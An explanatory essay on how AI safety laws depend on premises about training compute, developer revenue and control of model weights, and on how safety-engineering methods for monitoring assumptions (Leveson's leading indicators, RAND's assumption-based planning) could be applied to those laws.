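# Monitoring the assumptions about AI capability that are written into AI rules

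## What AI rules assume about AI capability

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cover only some models and companies. To decide which ones, lawmakers rely on what they believe about the technology at the time, such as how much computing a dangerous model takes to build, how many companies can pay for it, and who holds the finished product. A capability premise is a factual belief of this kind that a rule depends on. It can be true when a legislature votes and false two years later, while the wording of the rule stays the same. Monitoring capability premises means writing each one down, choosing a sign that would show it is no longer true, and deciding in advance who must reconsider the rule when that sign appears.

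### Training, running and counting

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets these weights. In the long first stage, called pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of data through the model, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This gives the model its general knowledge. Shorter stages follow, including fine-tuning on data for particular tasks and reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts the weights according to scores for the model's outputs. A foundation model is one with broad abilities that developers can adapt to many tasks. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability reached at a given time, and in ordinary speech a frontier model is one at or near that level.

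Inference means running the trained model. It requires the weights and suitable hardware but no further training, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and, with some effort, alter it. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Training and inference both use compute, which specialists count in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach a total of 10^26 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips working together at full speed would take just under four months.

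A model's training compute total depends partly on which convention is used. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. American state laws add fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and the European Union's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The published estimate and the legal figure can therefore differ for the same model. Neither figure includes inference. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that its inference can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training.

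Lawmakers still had practical reasons to count training compute. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, that an outsider can verify it afterwards, and that the largest runs cost so much that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But the article recommends the threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and it calls for a way to update the number.

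### Whom the laws cover

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and which required developers to report on models above that threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 critique, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that no model on the market had exceeded the threshold at the time. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order by then, but the figure remained in state law.

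| Law or proposal | Compute line | Who carries the heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut | Developers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 1, 2026 |
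| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26, plus revenue above $50 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | House discussion draft, June 2026 |
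| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending together | House bill, introduced July 23, 2026 |

The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one and works differently. Article 51 treats compute as evidence of capability, so a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones to avoid the extra obligations. The American texts define frontier models by compute, so whether a foundation model counts as one depends on whether its training took more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous it is.

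California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sorts developers into two tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and must report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must summarize the results of those assessments.

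New York started with a different design and then moved to California's. The original RAISE Act had a $100 million floor on compute costs and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. The March 2026 amendments dropped both features. They also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the $500 million revenue line, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Governor Hochul signed them on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match California's almost word for word. Illinois copied the same definitions in SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois law adds a requirement that an independent auditor check each large developer's compliance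 every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit and framework duties begin only in 2028.

A company's duties depend heavily on these numbers. For example, if a company with $300 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, California requires the short transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework or a summary of catastrophic risk. If the company's only model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, none of the three state laws would require anything of the company, even though that is nine times the European threshold.

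No federal statute sets such a line yet. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put the frontier provisions of their Great American AI Act draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in the same field. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause.

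### The beliefs inside the definitions

The state laws define a frontier model by the amount of compute used to train it, but they define catastrophic risk by its results: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The only link between the two definitions is the assumption that a large amount of training compute signals a danger of such harm. People who study these laws disagree about how well that assumption holds. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability false at the frontier, partly because developers can get more out of a trained model by using more compute for inference, which the thresholds do not count.

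The revenue tests assume that only a few companies develop the most powerful models. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said openly in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill reaches only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". California's legislature was more guarded. In its findings, it gave sparing smaller companies behind the frontier as a reason for the law's design, but conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. This is about as close as a current AI law comes to stating an assumption and how it could fail, but the findings don't specify any sign by which the legislature would recognize that these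 models had begun to pose such a risk.

Revenue is also an odd measure of who can build a dangerous model, since a laboratory can spend investors' money for years before it sells much. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a laboratory with $40 million in revenue would not be a frontier developer, whatever it had trained. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no revenue minimum for frontier developers, but its higher tiers require both a minimum revenue and a minimum level of AI development spending over 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue would therefore not enter either tier, even if it had spent $20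 billion.

The state laws also assume that a developer controls who uses its model and can restrict or withdraw it. They place duties on frontier developers, defined as people who have trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Developers lose that control when they publish a model's weights, but someone who only downloads and runs the weights has no duties under these laws. Developers also lose control if the weights are stolen. The laws require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but they count unauthorized copying as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would remove that condition and make the theft itself reportable.

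The last of these assumptions is that serious harm follows release. The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A company that uses a powerful model only internally therefore doesn't have to produce the report. California's law makes this assumption only in part, though. Its definition of catastrophic risk also covers development, storage and internal use, and large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers don't have to do this.

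### The regulator as a controller

Systems-safety engineers have terms for describing what happens when beliefs like these go out of date. A controller, which may be a device, a person or an organization, acts on a process to keep it safe. It rarely observes the process directly, so it relies on a process model, a picture of the process's current state and of how the process responds to intervention, which it corrects with feedback. In the simplest case, a thermostat, the process model is a single number, the temperature at the sensor. If someone moves the sensor next to a radiator, the rest of the house gets cold even though the thermostat still works as designed.

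In AI regulation, the controller is a legislature together with the agency that applies its law, and the process is the building and use of AI models. The duties in the statute are the control actions. Much of the process model is in the statute's definitions. It assumes that dangerous models take more than 10^26 operations to train, that the companies that matter earn more than $500 million, that whoever trains a model holds its weights, and that release is the moment to check it. Reports from developers provide the feedback.

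Suppose a small company finds a cheaper training method, uses 6 × 10^25 operations to build a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon, and publishes the weights. The three state laws do not require the company to produce a framework, a transparency report or an incident report, and they require nothing of the people who download the model. Every large developer files its documents on time, so compliance is complete, but the harm that the laws exist to prevent has become more likely. Stricter enforcement would change nothing, because the fault is in the process model, which placed the danger elsewhere.

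A threshold can also cover too many models. If models above the threshold are no longer exceptional, companies write frameworks and pay auditors for systems that pose no catastrophic risk. The Center for Data Innovation calls this "a compliance tax" and adds that it weakens the distinction that a special regime for frontier models depends on.

A regulator's mistake about whom to cover is hard to notice because the definitions that set the law's coverage also decide who must report. California encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too, but the statute defines those as events involving frontier models. The Illinois audits will test whether a large developer follows the law, so a developer could pass even if the law covers the wrong companies. California requires a yearly review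 of its definitions, but the incident reports and risk summaries the state receives describe models its legislature already thought dangerous, so evidence that other models have become dangerous has to come mostly from elsewhere.

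## How safety engineers monitor assumptions

A legislature that needs evidence from outside its own reporting system has to decide what to look for. Safety engineers have a similar problem with factories and aircraft, where there is far more to measure than anyone can study. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, advises writing down the assumptions on which a particular system's safety depends, and then monitoring those. She uses "leading indicator" to mean a sign that one of these assumptions is failing or weakening, seen early enough to prevent an accident.

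Most earlier work looked for indicators that would suit any plant. The chemical and oil industries spent decades on measures such as maintenance backlogs, small leaks, equipment failure rates and surveys of employees' attitudes to safety. Leveson thinks this effort achieved little and suspects that good universal indicators may not exist. NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. None of them helped to predict the loss or showed that the programme was becoming more dangerous.

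Her explanation is that major accidents usually follow a slow drift, in which people short of money or time relax one safeguard after another. Which safeguards matter depends on the system's design. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released toxic gas in 1984, safety depended partly on a refrigeration unit that kept a reactive chemical cool. The plant turned the unit off, most likely to save money, and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer give early warning. A regular check that the refrigeration was running would have revealed the shutdown, but a count of minor injuries would not have.

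The 600 metrics are limited evidence for her method. They show that a large volume of data is not enough, but a list drawn from the programme's assumptions might not have caught the drift in time either.

### The source in military planning

The idea of monitoring assumptions came from US Army planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed while helping the Army plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extrapolating trends into a single most likely future, which was reasonable during the Cold War but risky after the Soviet Union collapsed. With the new method, planners start from an existing plan and work out what must be true of the world for the plan to make sense.

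They then sort the assumptions with two tests. An assumption is important if its failure would force the organization to change its plans significantly. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date the planners consider.

RAND's test of importance is strict. The Army's concept for future war assumed that the Army would fight alongside allies, and the Army had spent a great deal preparing to do so. But its plans would still stand if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not important in RAND's sense. Another assumption, which the concept left unstated, was that American long-range weapons would be effective. If they were not, the whole concept would be in trouble. Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, renames important assumptions "load-bearing", and these are dangerous when they are also vulnerable.

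The book uses a dinner on a restaurant patio to show how planners deal with these assumptions. A shaping action is a step to keep an assumption true, such as phoning ahead for a table or having an unreliable car repaired. A hedging action is a step taken in advance in case the assumption fails anyway, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car if the first one breaks down. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption has become less likely to hold, such as a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner.

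Leveson adopted this vocabulary and changed some of it. Her signposts are foreseeable points at which the safety controls may need to change, such as new construction at a plant. Engineers specify the response to each one while designing the system. She adds assumption checking for changes that nobody foresaw, in which the people who manage the system's risks keep asking whether the assumptions still hold while it is running. She also uses "hedging" more broadly than RAND does, to include audits during operation and the response when an assumption fails.

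### From a hazard to an indicator

RAND's planners found assumptions by reading documents and questioning the people who wrote them, and they admitted that unstated assumptions were the hardest to find. Leveson's main addition is a procedure for finding them, based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her account of why accidents happen.

In older accident models, one failure leads to the next: moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, and the tank bursts. In STAMP, an accident happens when a system crosses a safety limit that its controls should have enforced, which can happen even if every part works as specified. In a handbook for engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded, their sensors produced a false signal, as such sensors normally do. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing and shut down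 the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the analysis that goes with STAMP. Leveson demonstrates it on TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance device that she helped certify. TCAS reads signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if two get too close, gives the pilots instructions for moving apart vertically. The steps are as follows.

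1. Engineers list the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to an accident in the worst conditions. One hazard is that TCAS helps to cause a pilot to lose control of the aircraft.
2. They turn each hazard into a safety constraint, a requirement that the system must always meet. Here, TCAS must not disrupt the pilot during critical phases of flight.
3. They draw the control structure, a map of who controls what and what information comes back. TCAS, the air traffic controller on the ground and the airline's operations centre all influence what the pilot does.
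4. They look for unsafe control actions. A controller may omit a necessary action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or carry on too long. TCAS could, for example, distract a pilot with an instruction in the middle of takeoff.
5. They design a control and write down what it assumes. The designers of TCAS let pilots switch these instructions off, on the assumption that pilots would do so only during takeoff or on the final approach to parallel runways.
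6. They choose an indicator. If pilots begin to switch the instructions off at other times, the protection has weakened, although nothing has broken.

The fifth step matters most for monitoring, because each new safeguard brings its own assumption, and somebody then has to check that too.

Other assumptions are used to set numbers. The TCAS specification required the device to handle up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The figure came from a forecast that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would go no higher for 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on this figure, and the TCAS engineers recorded the forecast next to it. A compute threshold in a statute is a similar kind of number, but without a forecast recorded beside it.

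Recording an assumption does little good unless somebody has the job of checking it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The safety design assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) if it conflicted with the controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. Leveson reports that the Swiss control centre responsible had for some time not kept two controllers on duty at night. One airline's training had long differed from what the design assumed, and apparently nobody had been checking it. Both problems could have been found before the collision.

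### Asking whether an assumption could fail

Leveson rejects the common practice of shortening a long list of hazards by estimating the probability of each one and dropping the least likely. A new technology has no record from which to calculate probabilities, and engineers' estimates can be badly wrong. The estimate for a battery failure on the Boeing 787 was one in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, almost 400 times the predicted rate. Many of the errors behind accidents, such as a misunderstanding in a software specification, are not random and so have no failure rate to estimate.

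Engineers often estimate a hazard's probability before they have worked out how it could come about, and people tend to judge an event unlikely when they cannot easily picture a cause. Once engineers have dismissed a hazard, nobody may look at it again. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers decided in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert and could not contribute to an accident. Its composition and manufacture later changed, and two explosions at the company's plants involved it. When the company designed another plant, its engineers still treated the catalyst as inert, and that plant had a serious accident too.

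Leveson therefore uses only two categories, possible and impossible. If an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime, it is vulnerable and stays under consideration. Sorting assumptions this way still involves some judgement of probability. Leveson treats a meteorite hitting an aircraft as impossible for practical purposes, for example, and she concedes that plausibility can be seen as a stand-in for likelihood. But she argues that a rough judgement of this sort leaves less room for error than a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million.

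This approach makes the list longer and requires engineers to plan for the worst case as well as the likely one. Leveson replies that an assumption can stay on the list without costly controls, since an occasional check may be enough, and that engineers can rank the indicators by the severity of the harm each one relates to. She adds that STPA seems much cheaper than older kinds of hazard analysis.

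Dewar and colleagues are more willing to use probability. If a list of assumptions becomes unmanageable, they let planners multiply each assumption's importance by its probability of failing and drop those with the lowest scores. They want planners to do this reluctantly and with the agreement of the organization's leaders, because an unlikely failure can still happen. Their example is the disappearance of the military threat in Europe, which planners might well have struck off such a list beforehand. A regulator with a small staff would probably need some version of this compromise, and should record which assumptions it decided not to monitor.

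### What each indicator needs

Leveson wants every indicator recorded with the assumption it belongs to, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption turns out to be false. In her example, NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority after the loss of Columbia, and any departure from technical safety requirements needed its approval. The assumption was that the authority would assess safety decisions independently. This could fail, for example, if reviews took so long that engineers started to work around them, so the indicator is how long the authority takes to review and approve requests. Someone is assigned to collect the figures, and if the times rise significantly, NASA reviews the cause and changes its procedures to bring them down.

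This indicator is useful because approval times can start to rise before anyone has bypassed a review. But the example doesn't specify how often to check or how large a rise counts as "significant", so a manager who would rather not act can always say that the rise is not significant yet. Dewar and colleagues set a higher standard. A signpost has to be a clear indication, meaning that it is unambiguous and not the product of deception. They also found this standard hard to meet. In one exercise they assumed that the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and the participants could not name any one event that would be enough to show this was happening. One UN peacekeeping mission might mean very little, so somebody would have to judge a series of events together.

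A clear warning can still have no effect. At Bhopal, an audit two years before the accident found that alarms, the flare tower and the gas scrubber were inoperable or inadequate, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone fixed them. Psychologists call one cause of such inaction defensive avoidance, the tendency to put off thinking about something that is stressful or conflicts with other goals. This is why Leveson wants the response settled before the assumption fails, because by the time a warning arrives, the people who would have to act on it have reasons to doubt it.

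The same people make poor monitors, and she suggests that an independent organization may need to do the checking, rather than project managers who have budgets and deadlines. But independence can erode over time. According to Leveson and Thomas, the US Government Accountability Office later documented this at NASA's Independent Technical Authority. The findings also have to reach whoever makes the decision. Years before the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had disproved the assumption that its O-rings, a pair of seals in the booster rockets, could not both fail from the same cause. But nobody recorded this in the database at the NASA centre that made the launch decision.

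Some responses have to begin before any warning arrives. Dewar and colleagues compare how much warning planners will get with how long the response takes to work. Planners can wait if the warning will come early enough, but they should consider acting now if it will come too late, or if no warning will come and the response is slow.

### The evidence so far

The most detailed trial took place at a waterworks in Cork, Ireland, that serves 120,000 people. Ioannis Dokas and his team had extended STPA with steps for choosing warning signs and deciding who should receive them, creating EWaSAP (Early Warning Sign Analysis based on STPA). He describes the trial in *Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis*, a 2014 report for the Irish Environmental Protection Agency. The team analysed only the chlorination process, which makes the water safe to drink. They found 43 warning signs, 37 of them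 new to the plant's safety management system. The signs ranged from a flow meter reading zero to a chlorine monitor that nobody had tested for more than six months. The manager and staff judged 14 of the signs important enough to add to the system.

The manager and staff accepted all 43 signs as genuine when the team went through the list with them, because they already used the signs tacitly in their everyday work. So the team mostly wrote down what experienced people already knew. This is a smaller achievement than discovering 37 unknown dangers, but it is useful because a new employee or an outside inspector can't use knowledge that exists only in a colleague's head. The results do not show that any of the signs prevented a failure.

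Dokas's team also built an online system for plant staff, engineers and public officials to share early warnings, and tested it at another plant, in County Limerick. Its use declined over time, and users suggested rewards for prompt reporting. Some experts wondered whether a court could use the recorded warnings after a disease outbreak, which might make people wary of entering them. The EPA report does not answer that question.

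The evidence from NASA concerns how much work the approach takes. When the Independent Technical Authority was being designed, an early version of Leveson's approach produced a list of 250 potential risks. Shaping and hedging actions could deal with most of them, so those risks did not need continual assessment. Even the full list was shorter than the list of 600 metrics the Shuttle programme was already collecting. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues describe a risk analysis of the same authority in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, as part of what they call an experimental application to NASA. Leveson also recalls that documenting the assumptions behind TCAS did not take unreasonable effort. She calls this anecdotal experience "clearly not scientific proof" and asks for more careful evaluations.

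Later work has mostly applied the method without testing whether it prevents accidents. Slides published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) contain a good example of a precise indicator. Each pilot has a flight director, a display that shows how to steer the aircraft, and one safety assumption is that the crew will switch both off together. If one stays on, the pilot who is flying may wrongly believe that the automatic throttle is maintaining speed. The proposed check compares the two settings in recorded flight data. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older techniques found, and others, at lower cost. But those comparisons concern the hazard analysis, not the indicators drawn from it, and Leveson and Thomas promote the technique.

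RAND's version has the same gap. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan for years would not prove it either without a rival plan for comparison. They settle for asking whether planners find the method useful. Dewar adds that it is hard to count surprises that never happened. He describes a manufacturing company whose plans relied on the unstated assumption that the economy would keep booming. His team pointed this out in late 2000, but too late to be much help, because the market turned before the company had fully considered what it would do in a downturn.

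So there is reasonable evidence that engineers can find and list assumptions this way at an acceptable cost. The claim that monitoring these assumptions prevents accidents still rests on argument and on retrospective studies of accidents.

### When the controller is a legislature

Leveson already includes government oversight agencies in her control structures, so applying the method to regulators does not require a new theory. But a legislature has much less power over an industry than an engineer has over a device such as TCAS, whose designers could add a switch. Lawmakers can act on some premises, for example by requiring developers to protect their weights, but they cannot keep dangerous models expensive to train if researchers find a cheaper way. Their limited influence makes them similar to the Army planners, who were mainly interested in assumptions about a world they could barely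 influence, and they have to rely on hedging where shaping is impossible.

Regulators also have less trustworthy information than engineers do. Engineers decide where to put their sensors, while regulators get much of their information from companies, which know that some answers could bring them new duties and so could gain from giving false ones. RAND's requirement that a signpost be hard to fake therefore matters much more for a developer's report about its own models than for a chlorine monitor.

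Someone would also have to choose a time horizon. Leveson considers anything that could happen during a system's lifetime, but a statute may have no end date, and over an unlimited period every assumption is vulnerable. Judging whether a premise could fail is manageable only over a limited period, such as five years. Ranking the assumptions by severity would not shorten the list much, because the main premises of the state AI laws all underlie protections against the same few catastrophes.

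Legislatures are also slow. Suppose that public data would show, six months in advance, that small companies would soon be able to build dangerous models, and that amending the law takes 18 months. The warning would come a year too late. By RAND's test, lawmakers would have to prepare before any warning appeared, for instance by giving an agency the power to change the threshold.

Legislators would also have to respond to a failed premise voluntarily. NASA's managers can order a subordinate to find out why approvals are taking longer and to fix the problem. A statute can require an agency to report that a premise has failed, but legislators can still leave the law as it is.

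## Finding and stating the premises in a law

An agency can report that a premise has failed only if someone has written the premise down. Statutes rarely state their premises. They contain duties, definitions and numbers, so a reader has to infer what must be true of AI for each provision to work as intended.

### Where to look

The best place to start looking for a law's premises is its definitions. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model using a training threshold of 10^26 operations, but doesn't give a reason for that figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives the reason that progress has come mostly from using more resources in training, so frontier models are "generally those that demand the most computational resources to train". It also acknowledges that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model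 capable of catastrophic harm.

Exemptions contain premises too. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a model's output does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get the information in "substantially similar" form without using a foundation model. The premise is that a model adds little danger by repeating information that is already public. Yet the committee's case for regulating these models is that, unlike a search engine, they can pull scattered information together and guide a user through it. The exemption's scope therefore depends on how a court reads "substantially similar".

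Legislators sometimes give their reasons in findings, or in the recitals that precede the articles of an EU law. Impact assessments, the official forecasts of what a proposed law will do, are another source, but they don't cover rules added after they were written. The European Commission published its assessment with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later, so the assessment could not have tested the 10^25 threshold.

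Veto messages and deleted clauses can reveal some of the premises a law leaves unstated. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 figure. Deleted clauses need more caution. The committee reports that SB 53's revenue line rose from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, so the higher figure may reflect a compromise rather than a belief about AI. It still has a premise, in the sense that something must be true for the line to work, whether or not any legislator believed it.

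Readers of a law can easily overlook when a duty begins. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, although the most serious risks may emerge well before that, according to the committee analysis. Recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require independent testing during training and development as well as deployment.

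Some of the beliefs behind a law are about how people behave. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Whether companies deserve that trust is a question for auditors and does not belong on a list of capability premises.

### The AI Act's built-in assumptions

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) read the European law in much the same way in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, with support or input from several of its members, including Amazon and Microsoft.

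They find that the original proposal assumed each AI system has a particular purpose, so that lawmakers could sort systems by the risk of their intended use. It also assumed that companies would develop and sell complete systems. ChatGPT undermined both assumptions in November 2022, because it could do many unrelated tasks and other companies could build products on its underlying model. The law was still under negotiation, so the EU institutions could add separate rules for general-purpose models.

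Those rules added new premises to the Act. It now uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and it describes the industry as a chain in which a model developer supplies a system developer, who supplies the business that uses the system. Meyers and colleagues think the industry already looks more like a network. Developers train models on one another's outputs and combine several models in one product. Platforms that host large numbers of models are very influential, but the Act barely mentions them. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, fit neither of the Act's main categories well. The researchers add that it is too early to tell whether a few large models will come to dominate, so the chain premise is in doubt but not clearly wrong.

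Their remedy is to write laws that need fewer premises. A general duty to share information about incidents, for example, would still apply after a change in who builds what. Where possible, this is better than monitoring, because nobody has to monitor a premise that the law does not need. But companies want to know in advance whether a law covers them. According to Meyers and colleagues, pressure for more specific criteria led the Commission to adopt a figure of 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. This gave companies more certainty but added another premise.

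Their work covers the first half of assumption monitoring: it identifies the assumptions and the developments that could make them false. They also recommend that the EU's AI Office reconsider the compute thresholds, but their main recommendations include no indicator or date for doing so.

### Two tests

A careful reader can find dozens of assumptions in a law and its supporting documents. Applying RAND's two tests in order, as questions about the rule, shortens the list.

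1. Would the rule have to change if this belief were false? If so, the premise is load-bearing.
2. Could the belief become false while the rule is in force? If so, it is vulnerable.

The committee analysis states that chatbots account for half of all internet activity. That is doubtful, but SB 53 would need no amendment if it were wrong, so the first question rules the claim out. The law certainly depends on the belief that training a model takes some computation, since the threshold would be meaningless otherwise. But that belief can't become false, so the second question rules it out.

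It saves work to ask how much of a law depends on a premise before asking how likely the premise is to fail. A lawyer can answer the first question from the law's text and purpose, while the second requires technical knowledge. This order also stops people from discarding a premise as unlikely to fail before they have seen how much depends on it.

The answers depend on the design of the rule as well as on the technology. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A threshold used that way does little harm if it catches some ordinary models, because the regulator will clear them after the closer look. California's law has no step for clearing them, so it depends much more on the assumption that few ordinary models cross the line. The AI Act falls between the two, because developers can contest their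 classification, but under Article 52 they are expected to succeed only "exceptionally".

### A worked example

SB 53 is unusual in stating the purpose of its definition of "frontier model". Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The law's premises are whatever must be true for the number in the definition to serve that purpose.

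Imagine two lists, one of all the models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and one of all the models at the frontier. The definition works if the lists match and if someone can check that they do. It protects the public only if the dangerous models are on them. That gives four premises:

- Every frontier model takes more than 10^26 operations to train.
- Few models above 10^26 are behind the frontier.
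- Someone other than the developer can find out which side of the line a model is on.
- The models that could cause a catastrophe are at the frontier.

By its own wording, the statute depends on the premise that no frontier model falls below its compute threshold, and that premise now looks false. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which California also counts. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models to be above the threshold. So the premise may still hold for the best model at a given time, but not for every model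 at the frontier.

The assumption that few ordinary models exceed the threshold becomes less accurate as computing gets cheaper. Projections by the research group Epoch AI indicate that any threshold will come to cover a large number of models unless regulators raise it.

Training compute has also become harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on later training stages and on synthetic data, so an outsider who estimates only the pre-training run can miss much more of the total.

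The link between the frontier and catastrophe needs separate attention, because the yearly review could miss a change in it. The Department must keep the definition fitted to the frontier, and it could correctly report that the definition fits even if, that same year, a cheap model well behind the frontier became able to help with a biological weapon. The Department may consider any evidence relevant to the law's purposes, but no provision requires it to ask whether models behind the frontier pose such risks.

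### From a vague premise to a measurable one

"Frontier models take the most compute" is too vague to check. "The most" is relative, while the law uses a fixed number, and the sentence doesn't identify the models or the date. A checkable version would be: "On December 31, 2027, at least nine of the ten highest-scoring general-purpose models released that year had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, counted as SB 53 counts them."

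The checker also needs a rule for missing figures, since developers often keep their compute totals private. Suppose six of the ten models are above the line, two are below it and two are unknown. The premise has failed, whatever the missing figures are. If seven are above, one is below and two are unknown, the checker should record the result as "unknown", because recording it as "holds" would reward developers for withholding their figures.

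The choice of ten models and a limit of nine is a matter of judgement, and a different way of counting could reverse the result. A company might have one model above the line and three slightly weaker ones below it. It would pass a test of each developer's best model but could cause a test of the top ten models to fail. The method of counting should depend on the legal duty. California requires transparency reports for individual models, so a count of models suits that duty, while a count of developers suits the duty to publish a safety framework.

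A premise record keeps these decisions together. The illustrative record below extends the fields that Leveson wants for every indicator and is filled in for the example. SB 53 does not require anything like it.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | One sentence that could turn out false | At least nine of the year's ten highest-scoring models took more than 10^26 operations to train |
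| Provision | The part of the law that depends on it | Definition of "frontier model" |
| Origin | Who stated it and where, or "inferred" | Inferred from section 22757.14 and the committee analysis |
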